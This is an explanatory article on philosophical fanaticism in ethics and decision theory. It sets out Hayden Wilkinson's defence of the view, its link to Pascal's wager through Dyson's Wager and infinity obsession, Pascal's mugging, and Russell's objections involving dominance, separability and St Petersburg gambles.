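# Does fanaticism lead to Pascal's wager? Hayden Wilkinson's defence and its critics

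## Pascal's wager and the thesis about finite values

In decision theory and ethics, fanaticism is the thesis that a tiny probability of a large enough finite good is better than a modest good for certain. It implies, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for sure. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) defends the thesis mainly by arguing that denying it has consequences that are even harder to believe. Many philosophers reject fanaticism. A standard objection is that it leads to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost.

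### Pascal's bet

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician whose interest in gambling led him to study probability, set out the wager in the notes that make up his *Pensées*. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, and asked instead which way it is better to bet. The notes contain several arguments about how to bet, and the one now called Pascal's wager relies on expected value.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50. Refusing the toss is worth $0, so a person who cares only about the money, and values each dollar equally, should take it.

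Pascal's problem has the same form with one strange entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets it out as a table in which p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers of any size:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

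The top row comes to (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁). Any positive number times infinity is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference, so the sum is infinite. The bottom row contains only finite numbers, so its sum is finite. The argument works for any p above zero, whether a half or one in a trillion, and however much worldly pleasure the believer gives up. The only exception is an infinitesimal p, which Pascal himself rules out.

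An infinite value in the table causes a problem for Pascal. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. That plan also has infinite expected value, and so does a plan to wager only if you win a lottery with a million tickets. Wagering outright is therefore no longer the one best option, which Hájek and Jackson report as a reason to think the argument invalid. This does not help anyone who wants to prefer a certain finite reward, though, because that reward still has a lower expected value than either plan.

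The wager may not need an infinite reward. Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so there is a smallest nonzero probability that any of them assigns to God's existence. Hájek and Jackson point out that a large enough finite reward would then work for everyone who gives God some chance. If the most doubtful of them puts the chance at one in a trillion, a reward worth several trillion times the stake is enough. The wager would still seem outrageous for mostly the same reasons, which is why a thesis about finite values can attract the same suspicion.

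### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson is concerned with moral value, meaning how good an outcome is overall, rather than with rewards to the person choosing. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria and will prevent one more death with your money. Wilkinson stipulates this certainty for simplicity, though no real donor could have it. The other charity researches how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers might support blissful minds indefinitely. There is a minute probability that your donation makes the difference between the research failing and succeeding, and so brings infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

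Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed positronium as a medium for computation. The physics is doubtful, but the case only requires that nobody can rule it out completely.

Each donation is what decision theorists call a lottery, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Comparing the two lotteries also requires a view about how value grows with the number of lives. Wilkinson assumes totalism, or the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the total value of the lives in it. On this view, adding good lives increases value without limit, and two billion happy lives contain twice the value of one billion equally happy ones.

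If we combine the total view with expected value theory, on which the lottery with the higher expected value is always better, then funding the research is better than buying the bednets. Even if the research has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, its expected value is infinite, while that of the bednets is one life. The research would still rank higher if the $2,000 saved a billion people from malaria. Someone who follows this ranking will almost certainly let people die and achieve nothing by it, and Wilkinson concedes that he intuitively recoils from this.

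Both assumptions matter. If each extra life added less value than the one before, up to some ceiling, then saving one life for certain would be better than a small enough chance of any prize, however large. But giving up the total view does not automatically avoid the problem. Averageism, for example, ranks outcomes by the average value of the lives that ever exist, and the problem returns if the case involves blissful lives of unlimited length instead of unlimited numbers of lives. Wilkinson finds that most well-known theories of value lead to similar verdicts when combined with expected value theory.

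### The definition

Dyson's Wager has an infinite prize. The thesis that Wilkinson goes on to define does not mention one. It compares two lotteries:

- L_safe gives a value of v for certain.
- L_risky gives a value of V with probability ε, and otherwise a value of 0.

**Fanaticism** is the thesis that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that L_risky is better than L_safe, whichever cardinal scale represents the values.

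Suppose v is one life saved and ε is one in a billion. Under expected value theory, L_risky is worth V ÷ 1,000,000,000 lives, so it is better than L_safe when V is more than one billion. If V is two billion, L_risky has an expected value of two lives, compared with one for L_safe, even though L_risky has a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of failing. In general, L_risky is better when V is greater than v ÷ ε.

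In the definition, the sure value and the probability are chosen first, and V only has to be large enough for that pair, so no single finite V has to beat the sure value at every probability. If the sure value is one life, two billion lives are enough at a probability of one in a billion. At one in a trillion, their expected value is only 0.002 of a life, and V would have to be more than a trillion lives.

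Fanaticism is also weaker than expected value theory, because it does not fix how large V must be. A cautious person might demand a trillion lives, or 10⁵⁰, before accepting the one-in-a-billion chance. That person still accepts fanaticism if, for every probability and every sure value, some finite number of lives would be enough. To reject fanaticism, one must hold that for at least one probability and one modest good, no finite prize is large enough.

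The clause about scales makes the thesis stronger than it looks. A value of 0 is just a reference point, like zero degrees Celsius, so an outcome with that value could be a world where billions of people are flourishing. The thesis depends on the size of the differences in value between outcomes, so it also covers choices in which every outcome is wonderful or every outcome is terrible.

Wilkinson makes V finite, although the motivating example is infinite, because some readers think infinite value is impossible. One respectable reason to think so is that standard versions of expected utility theory contain a continuity axiom, which requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Infinite rewards violate this axiom, because any nonzero chance of heaven is better than $1 and a zero chance is worse, so no chance is exactly as good as $1.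 Someone convinced by this could dismiss Dyson's Wager as ill-formed, but they could not dismiss fanaticism that way, since every number in its definition is finite. The restriction therefore lets the thesis apply to people who do not believe in infinite value, though it does not block conclusions about infinite prizes for those who do.

### Who calls what fanaticism

The word "fanaticism" has changed its meaning, which makes the literature confusing. Nick Bostrom, in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), used "the fanaticism problem" for a difficulty about infinite values. He was examining a decision rule that puts the probability of infinite good ahead of every finite consideration. Under that rule, an act that raised this probability by 0.00000000000001% would be right even if it was certain to wipe out a million human species. Bostrom saw that large finite stakes cause a similar problem, but thought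 infinite stakes made it worse. One can often turn down a gamble on a vast finite good because the chance of success is too small, but no chance above zero is too small if the good is infinite.

Nick Beckstead (2013), in his doctoral dissertation, also reserved "fanaticism" for infinite goods and called the finite thesis "recklessness". He explains the difference with a shop run by God, where every item costs $20 and you have only $20. One item adds a million years to your life and works 99% of the time. Another works half the time and adds a number of years that begins with a 1, but the label has faded and you cannot count the zeros. A third offers a chance of living forever, but the odds on its label have faded. The reckless customer wants to know how many zeros there are before choosing, while the fanatic buys the chance of living forever without asking.

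Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the finite thesis "recklessness" because other authors have used "fanaticism" for several different things. They use "infinity obsession" for the infinite thesis, on which any nonzero probability of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff for certain. Wilkinson moved the word "fanaticism" to the finite thesis. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, follows him and remarks that Bostrom's term comes from another context and seems to have caught on.

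### The mugger in the alley

People often mention Pascal's wager together with Pascal's mugging, which has no infinite payoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the name in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim pays. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and even 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion threes.

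Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. Before he does, he wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

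The mugging is more than an application of fanaticism. Fanaticism holds the probability fixed while the prize grows, but in the mugging the probability can change with the prize. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. If credence always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, a bigger promise would never raise the expected value of paying. Yudkowsky worried that it does not always fall that fast, because some formal accounts of evidence give shorter hypotheses higher probabilities, and a very short hypothesis can describe a colossal number. Someone could accept fanaticism and still deny this claim about what to believe.

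The mugging also involves another person who wants something. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* accepts the wager in moral cases but thinks a better account of strategic interaction might let one refuse the mugger. The commenter admits having no concrete proposal. Such an account would not help with Dyson's Wager, which involves no threats or promises.

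### The objection

The objection from Pascal's wager has two premises:

1. If fanaticism is true, then any probability above zero of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff for certain.
2. It is unacceptable that any such probability, however small, is better than any finite payoff for certain.
3. Therefore, fanaticism is false.

The verdict about infinite payoffs would have you pass up a certain cure for every disease on Earth for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinitely many blissful lives. That is supposed to be bad enough by itself, so the objection does not involve God. To reach Pascal's own conclusion, one would still have to give God some positive probability, and decide which god to bet on and whether unbelievers might be rewarded too, but the objector can leave all of that open.

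The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep fanaticism has to reject a premise. Wilkinson rejects the second. He does not reject the first, even though he carefully keeps V finite. He derives the infinite verdict in Dyson's Wager from the finite thesis and one weak further principle. In his conclusion he accepts that verdict, which is that a tiny probability of infinite moral gain is better than a modest finite gain for certain.

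## How a thesis about finite values reaches infinite payoffs

The objection's first premise is that fanaticism commits you to infinity obsession. Fanaticism is a thesis about finite values, so this premise needs an argument. Wilkinson gives one, and Beckstead and Thomas give another. Both are short, and neither assumes expected value theory.

### The two derivations

Wilkinson compares three lotteries, with the same tiny probability ε in the two risky ones:

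| Lottery | With probability ε | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| L_infinite | infinitely many blissful lives | 0 |
| L_risky | a finite value V | 0 |
| L_safe | 1 | 1 |

If one life saved counts as 1, then L_infinite and L_safe are the two donations in Dyson's Wager. The derivation has three steps:

1. By fanaticism, some finite V is large enough to make L_risky better than L_safe. Fix V at that size.
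2. L_infinite is better than L_risky. This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and likelier to reach some. Both lotteries have probability ε of reaching any level above 0 and up to V. Above V, L_risky has no chance at all, while L_infinite still has probability ε.
3. If one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. So L_infinite is better than L_safe.

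The same steps work for any ε above zero and any finite sure value in place of 1.

Even a fanatic who is cautious about finite gambles has to prefer the research to the bednets. Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. An expected value maximiser would give up one certain life for that chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives, while a cautious fanatic might require 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Saving infinitely many lives is better than saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the same chance of doing that is enough for the cautious fanatic too.

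Wilkinson's value function gives real numbers only to outcomes that differ by finite amounts. An outcome with infinitely more value falls outside it, and he ranks that outcome above every finite one without giving it a number. Pascal's argument multiplies ∞ by a probability, but Wilkinson's derivation does not, so problems with multiplying infinity do not affect it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as HaydenW, he calls it "pretty crude and unhelpful" to give such an outcome the value ∞, because what that means depends on the number system.

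Beckstead and Thomas use statewise dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world. Their example is someone who is reckless (their word for fanatical) about years of happy life. Option A is a ticket with a tiny chance of winning infinitely many happy years. Option B is the same ticket, but the prize is some finite number of happy years, y. Option C is 100 happy years for certain. Recklessness implies that, for some y, B is better than C. A turns out at least as well as B whether or not the ticket wins, so A is at least as good as B. By transitivity, A is better than C, so the reckless person is infinity obsessed, ranking a tiny chance of infinitely many happy years above a certain 100.

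They list four premises: recklessness, transitivity, statewise dominance, and the claim that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one. The last premise is stronger than necessary. The infinite payoff only has to be at least as good as y years, because B is already strictly better than C.

### What changes when the prize is infinite

The derivation does not make the finite and infinite theses equivalent. In Beckstead and Thomas's account, whether a reckless agent gambles on a given finite prize still depends on the probability. Someone might give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two billion, then change their mind on learning that the chance is one in a trillion. When the prize is infinite, however, an infinity-obsessed person would take the finite payoff only if they had definitive evidence that the prize was impossible.

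Fanaticism lets the finite value V grow as the probability shrinks. But an infinite payoff is better than every finite V, so the same prize is good enough at every probability.

### From infinity obsession to a bet on God

Infinity obsession does not establish Pascal's conclusion that you should bet on God. It compares a chance of an infinite payoff with a guaranteed finite payoff, but real choices rarely look like that. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) points out that whatever you do now, you might end up wagering for God later. If you ignore the wager and go for a beer, there is still some chance that you will convert, and he thinks this is true even if you practise devil worship. Every option then carries some chance of heaven, and infinity obsession does not rank one such option above another.

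The wagerer needs a stronger thesis, which Beckstead and Thomas call generalised infinity obsession. Under this thesis, a higher probability of an infinite payoff, with nothing otherwise, is better than a lower probability of the same payoff, with a finite prize otherwise, however good that prize is.

They derive it from infinity obsession and eventwise dominance. Under eventwise dominance, A is better than B overall if A is at least as good as B supposing some proposition is true, and better than B supposing it is false. For example, suppose A offers a two-in-a-million chance of infinite value and nothing otherwise, while B offers a one-in-a-million chance of the same infinite value and a cure for every disease otherwise. Suppose also that A yields the infinite value whenever B does.

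- Suppose B pays out its infinite prize. Then A does too, and they are equally good.
- Suppose it does not. Then B gives the cure for certain, while A still has a chance of just over one in a million of infinite value. By infinity obsession, A is better.

By eventwise dominance, A is better overall, even though choosing it means giving up an almost certain cure to add one in a million to the chance of the infinite prize. Stochastic dominance would not establish this, because B is far more likely than A to turn out at least as well as the cure. In his paper, Wilkinson derives only the simple form, so a fanatic could accept his derivation and still reject eventwise dominance, though that would be an unusual combination. Beckstead and Thomas consider this use of eventwise dominance relatively uncontroversial, since even risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows for risk aversion, is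 compatible with it.

The generalised thesis also deals with mixed strategies, such as the plan to wager for God only if a coin lands heads. In Pascal's arithmetic, this plan has the same infinite expected value as wagering outright. Hájek adds that if every act carries some chance of ending in a wager for God, then every act has infinite expected value and practical reasoning is useless. Schlesinger replies by adding a rule that one should maximise the probability of winning the prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but notes that Pascal never appeals to it. A fanatic who accepts eventwise dominance does not need the rule, because dominance already implies that halving the chance of heaven makes an option worse.

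Rival gods are a more serious difficulty. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, analyse them with surreal numbers, a system that contains infinite numbers but keeps the familiar rules of arithmetic. In this system half of the infinite number ω is smaller than ω, so wagering outright beats every mixed strategy. They then imagine three possible gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. The two options that matter are these:

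| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Suppose you give Zeus a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1 and no god 0.1. Worshipping Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10, and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth more, at 0.3ω + 50 against 0.1ω + 50. The best bet depends on how likely each god is, so anyone using the wager still has to consider the evidence about religion.

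The sizes of the rewards also matter. If Apollo offers a larger infinity than the other two, atheism is the better bet even on the first set of probabilities, where Apollo has only a one-in-ten chance of existing. Generalised infinity obsession does not cover this case, because it compares different chances of the *same* infinite payoff. It also leaves out infinite losses. Secular projects can be rivals too, since funding research into positronium computers might offer a better chance of infinite value than going to Mass.

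Even if there were only one possible infinite payoff, you would have to know which act makes it more likely. Beckstead and Thomas worry that we often have no idea, which philosophers call cluelessness. This is a problem even when the stakes are finite, but it is worse for someone who is infinity-obsessed, because an inconceivably small change in the probability of an infinite payoff can determine what they should do. If our probabilities for infinite payoffs are also imprecise, almost any option might be permissible.

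None of this helps much against the objection, which does not need Pascal's conclusion about God.

### Ways to block the derivation

Denying that infinite payoffs are possible would keep a fanatic from facing Dyson's Wager, but only if their probability is exactly zero, which is much harder to defend than a tiny probability. Hájek mentions that a thoroughgoing atheist may give God a probability of zero, but this would not be enough, because the payoff need not come from God. Beckstead and Thomas think that current cosmology leaves several kinds of infinite payoff open. Wilkinson, posting as HaydenW, writes that there is pretty good evidence that spacetime has infinite volume. Happy lives spread evenly across it would be better than any finite total, and he sees nothing logically impossible in this, even if nobody could arrange it in practice.

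A subtler reply is that infinite payoffs are possible but no better than finite ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, discuss a problem that might support this reply. If the future already contains infinite value, many theories, including the total view, seem to imply that no available act is better than any other. Adding infinitely many lives would then be no improvement, but neither would saving someone from malaria, so the reply gives us no reason to prefer funding bednets. Tarsney and Wilkinson think there are reasonable prospects for extending the total view to infinite worlds. On many of the extensions, when we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can ignore the rest. We cannot do this in Dyson's Wager, where the donation might affect an infinite part.

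The dominance principles might also fail once infinite values are involved. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell shows that the usual formulation of stochastic dominance is wrong in some such cases, and he lists Wilkinson among the philosophers who use it. In one case, Hell and Heaven each have uncountably many circles, and Sepehr must choose between a lottery over the circles of Hell and a lottery over the circles of Heaven. The probabilities are so strange that for any circle of Hell you name, the first lottery is certain to do at least that well, and for any circle of Heaven you name, the second has no chance of doing at least that well. The two lotteries therefore have the same chance of doing at least as well as any particular circle, so the usual principle implies that certain damnation is at least as good as certain salvation.

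Under Russell's repaired principle, one lottery dominates another if we can pair their outcomes, without changing either lottery's probabilities, so that the first lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair. No such pairing exists in Sepehr's case, because every circle of Hell is worse than every circle of Heaven.

Wilkinson's step passes this test. The infinite payoff and V each have probability ε, so we can match them with each other, and we can match 0 with 0. L_infinite does at least as well in each pair. No matching works in the other direction, because no outcome of L_risky is as good as the infinite payoff, so L_infinite is strictly better. Russell shows that the old principle can also fail when some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others, but 0, V and the infinite payoff have a clear order. The derivation therefore still works with the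 repaired principle, and Beckstead and Thomas's version never used stochastic dominance.

Fanatics have their own reason to be suspicious of statewise dominance. Fanaticism makes it possible to construct generalised St Petersburg gambles, which have infinitely many possible outcomes, all finite, and are better than every one of those outcomes. A fanatic could avoid this result by rejecting dominance, which would also block the derivation of infinity obsession. But Beckstead and Thomas think it would be remarkable to reject dominance in the simple case of one ticket and two prizes. A fanatic who instead accepts that a gamble can be better than all its outcomes would still be infinity-obsessed.

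That leaves transitivity, which some philosophers reject. Wilkinson answers that the most compelling arguments against it assume more than one basic kind of value, whereas he considers theories with only one.

### Wilkinson's own view of the wager

Pascal's argument was about what is good for the person choosing, and fanaticism may be false about self-interest. Bradley Monton argues that we live only once, and not for long, so we cannot count on long shots to succeed over many repetitions. Wilkinson accepts that this seems a good reason to reject fanatical verdicts about one's own life. He finds it less convincing in ethics, where countless people's decisions determine how well the world goes, and fanatical choices would eventually produce good results if enough people made them. If fanaticism is false about self-interest, Pascal's original wager cannot be derived from Wilkinson's thesis.

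Wilkinson, commenting on the forum as HaydenW, accepts the wager in moral cases but hopes to avoid the mugging. He writes that the wager follows from fanaticism fairly straightforwardly, "with some minor provisos". He does not list the provisos, but if one is that we must know which act makes an infinite good more likely, it is not minor. Elsewhere on the forum, he says that a good agent should first consider all the ways an act could backfire and give them appropriate probabilities, and he calls doing this properly an enormous "if".

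He hopes to avoid the mugging by appealing to the mugger's strategic behaviour, but he does not think the possibility of repeated demands helps. Suppose losing every dollar you will ever earn has a value of −5,000,000, and you assign probability p to the mugger being able to deliver. A promise worth more than 5,000,000 ÷ p would then justify handing over everything, so the threat of further demands would not make it wrong to pay the first time.

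Accepting the moral wager might make little difference to what we do now, if the best way to pursue infinite value is to help humanity survive and flourish, which we already have reason to do. But it would still change our reasons. Beckstead and Thomas note that your main self-interested reason to avoid smoking might be that you could live until someone discovers how to give you infinite value, with the awfulness of lung cancer a relatively minor consideration.

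They also describe a future case, "Infinite research vs. utopia", in which the two aims conflict. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, though not certain, that an infinite payoff is impossible, and they are right. They can spend a vast stock of resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into achieving infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue even as each failure makes them more certain that it is hopeless. They could eventually decide that the odds of winning a fixed finite prize were too poor and build the utopia instead, but they would give up on an infinite prize only if they became completely certain that success was impossible, and perhaps they never would.

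## Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism, and Russell's objections

Wilkinson objects to avoiding the infinite verdict because doing so means rejecting fanaticism, which he argues has even more absurd consequences. His four arguments for this are all about finite payoffs.

Wilkinson also gives little weight to the intuition against fanaticism, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In both studies, people ignored chances they should have taken seriously. But someone who understands what 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ means may still find the gamble absurd, so the case for fanaticism has to rest mainly on the positive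 arguments.

### The continuum argument

The argument starts with one life saved for certain. You can swap it for a 0.999999 probability of saving 10¹⁰ lives, which seems an excellent trade. You can then swap that for a far larger number of lives, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999999. Each new option seems better than the last, because the payoff grows enormously while the probability barely falls. After about 20.7 million swaps, the probability is below one in a billion. By transitivity, this last lottery is better than saving one life for certain. More swaps would bring the probability as close to zero as you like, so fanaticism is true.

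The argument depends on the premise that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for. Wilkinson calls this premise Minimal Tradeoffs. He admits that rejecting it has no obvious problems beyond being counterintuitive. Anyone who rejects it would be accepting something close to timidity.

Beckstead and Thomas make timidity harder to accept. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and we change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like a great improvement, since the only loss is one life in a case with a probability of 0.1%. Each further round multiplies the larger payoff by ten and takes one more life from the smaller one. After 1,000 rounds in all, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks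 no payoff could make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9% has to say that at least one of these rounds was not an improvement.

### Scale and sensitivity

Wilkinson's second argument is a dilemma based on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two lotteries by the same positive number does not change which lottery is better. He finds this plausible because, on the total view, an extra life is worth the same however many lives there already are.

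Suppose you reject fanaticism because you think a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Suppose you also think a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is better than saving one person for certain. Scale Independence implies that this second ranking still holds when both numbers of people are multiplied by 1,000. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion people would then be better than saving 1,000 for certain, which contradicts your first judgment. People who think value has an upper limit generally respond by rejecting Scale Independence.

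If you think no number would be enough, however small the certain good, you have a different problem. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no payoff at the lower one, even saving more people than there are atoms in the universe, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise, you could get from certainty to one in a billion by a series of improvements, as in the continuum argument.

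Fanatics also attach great importance to the tiny difference between a probability of zero and one slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that this is a difference in kind, because it separates the impossible from the possible. This reply matters even more for the wager than for fanaticism, since raising the probability of an infinite prize from zero to any positive number outweighs every finite good.

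### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks his last two arguments are the strongest. They adapt an old objection to averageism. Under averageism, whether you should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives count towards the average. It seems absurd that you should need to study Egyptology to decide.

The total view avoids this problem when you know what happened in the past. Adding the same amount of past value to every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged, and Wilkinson thinks it should also leave the ranking of lotteries unchanged. He calls this Background Independence. But he argues that if you reject fanaticism, uncertainty about how good or bad the past was can change which option is better, even though you cannot affect the past.

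In one example, you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. Your uncertainty about the past's value follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much thicker tails than the normal distribution. There is a 50% chance that the past's value lies within a billion lives of the distribution's centre.

Now pick some level of total value and ask how likely each option is to reach it. If the past alone reaches that level, both options do. The difference comes from cases where the past falls short:

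- **Saving one life** closes the gap only if the past falls short by no more than one life. The distribution is so wide that the probability of this is never more than about 0.32 in a billion.
- **The gamble** closes the gap if it succeeds and the past falls short by no more than a trillion lives. For a level at the centre of the distribution, the probability of such a shortfall is almost a half, so the gamble closes the gap with a probability of almost 0.5 in a billion.

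The gamble also does better at every other level, so it stochastically dominates saving one life. This result requires the thick tails. With a normal distribution, nearly all the probability below a level far enough under the centre lies within one life of that level, so saving one life for certain does better there.

Someone who rejects fanaticism might think that this gamble, taken alone, is no better than the certain life, and that no larger prize at those odds would change this. The Egyptology Objection is that, if they accept stochastic dominance, they must still prefer the gamble when they are this uncertain about ancient Egypt.

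For the Indology Objection, Wilkinson moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society that we know less about. Suppose that years of research could tell you exactly how good life there was. By Background Independence, you already know that you would judge the gamble no better than the certain life, whatever you discovered. Yet until you do the research, you must judge the gamble better. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism.

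Our uncertainty about ancient Egypt probably does not have the right shape, because we know enough to rule out arbitrarily large amounts of value there. Wilkinson accepts this, but the unaffected background could also include the rest of the universe. He cites Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about life on other planets does have the right shape. If so, stochastic dominance alone supports many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better, and rejecting fanaticism would not save us from much.

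### Russell's coin flips

The Egyptology Objection appeals to the idea that unaffected parts of the world should not matter. The general form of this idea is separability, the principle that one lottery is better than another exactly when it is still better after we add the same background lottery to both.

Separability also supports the continuum argument. Suppose you can create a trillion happy lives with a probability of 0.999, or one happy life with the remaining probability of 0.001. The first option is clearly better. Now suppose that one happy life will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option now gives a 0.999 probability of a trillion and one lives, while the second guarantees one life. By separability, the first is still better, which is the sort of trade the continuum argument needs.

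Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Russell's example uses one coin that is flipped until it lands heads and a separate bonus coin that is flipped once. Lottery W depends only on the first coin and creates 2 lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lottery X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and otherwise one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Lottery Y is the same as X, but with the bonus coin's heads and tails swapped.

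| | Bonus heads: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd | … | Bonus tails: 1st flip | 2nd | 3rd | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

W has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either. If one lottery is run here and another in a distant galaxy, separability implies that W + W is better than X + W, which is better than X + Y. But X + Y and W + W produce the same number of lives however the coins land, so W + W would have to be better than itself.

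Russell keeps stochastic dominance, so he concludes that either separability is false or something besides the number of lives matters. If separability is false, what happens in a distant galaxy sometimes affects which option is better, and we should be less confident in claims that it obviously cannot. However, Wilkinson's original paper does not assume full separability. Its Background Independence principle covers only backgrounds that are known for certain, and Russell agrees that this principle is consistent with stochastic dominance.

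### Why the Indology argument undermines itself

Russell objects more directly to the Indology argument. He thinks it depends on a principle he calls Negative Reflection: if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better now. Without this principle, you could not infer what to conclude today from what you would conclude after years of research. But he proves that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

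The proof uses a generalised St Petersburg gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas show how to build from fanaticism. For any finite payoff, fanaticism implies that there is a second payoff so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A lottery with a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on forever is then better than every one of its possible outcomes.

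That is already strange, because it violates what they call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Suppose you hold tickets for two such gambles, A and B, which have the same payoffs but depend on separate coins. Whatever B pays, you would prefer an unplayed A to that payoff. But A cannot be better than B, because the two have the same chances of the same payoffs.

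Russell makes B's payoffs slightly better than A's, so by stochastic dominance, B is better than A. If you then learned B's payoff, it would be finite, and A would be better than that payoff. So whatever B's result, B is not better than A given that result. By Negative Reflection, it follows that B is not better than A, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

The fanatic therefore has the same problem that Wilkinson raised for his opponents. The fanatic prefers B while knowing that, whatever they learn about B, they will wish they had A. The premises of the Indology argument also cannot all be true, since they imply both that fanaticism is true and that it is false.

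A fanatic could give up Negative Reflection, and some philosophers have independent reasons to do so. Together with stochastic dominance, the principle rules out incomparable outcomes, where neither is better but they are not equally good either. Some people think a mountain hike and a moving play are incomparable. But giving up Negative Reflection also means giving up the Indology argument, and it doesn't end the conflict. A similar principle about options that are "at least as good" allows for incomparability, and it also rules out fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance.

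Russell leaves open whether fanaticism is true, writing "I don't know." If we restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, it avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, given stochastic dominance and an assumption about trading off value between places. A reflection principle restricted to questions with finitely many answers, combined with Background Independence and a few other assumptions, implies that either fanaticism or its counterpart for losses is true. But Russell worries that these restrictions have little independent motivation, since the reasons for accepting the restricted principles seem to support the unrestricted ones too.

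### Finite prizes with infinite trouble

Generalised St Petersburg gambles also matter for Pascal's wager because they have the features that made an infinite prize troubling, even though every payoff is finite.

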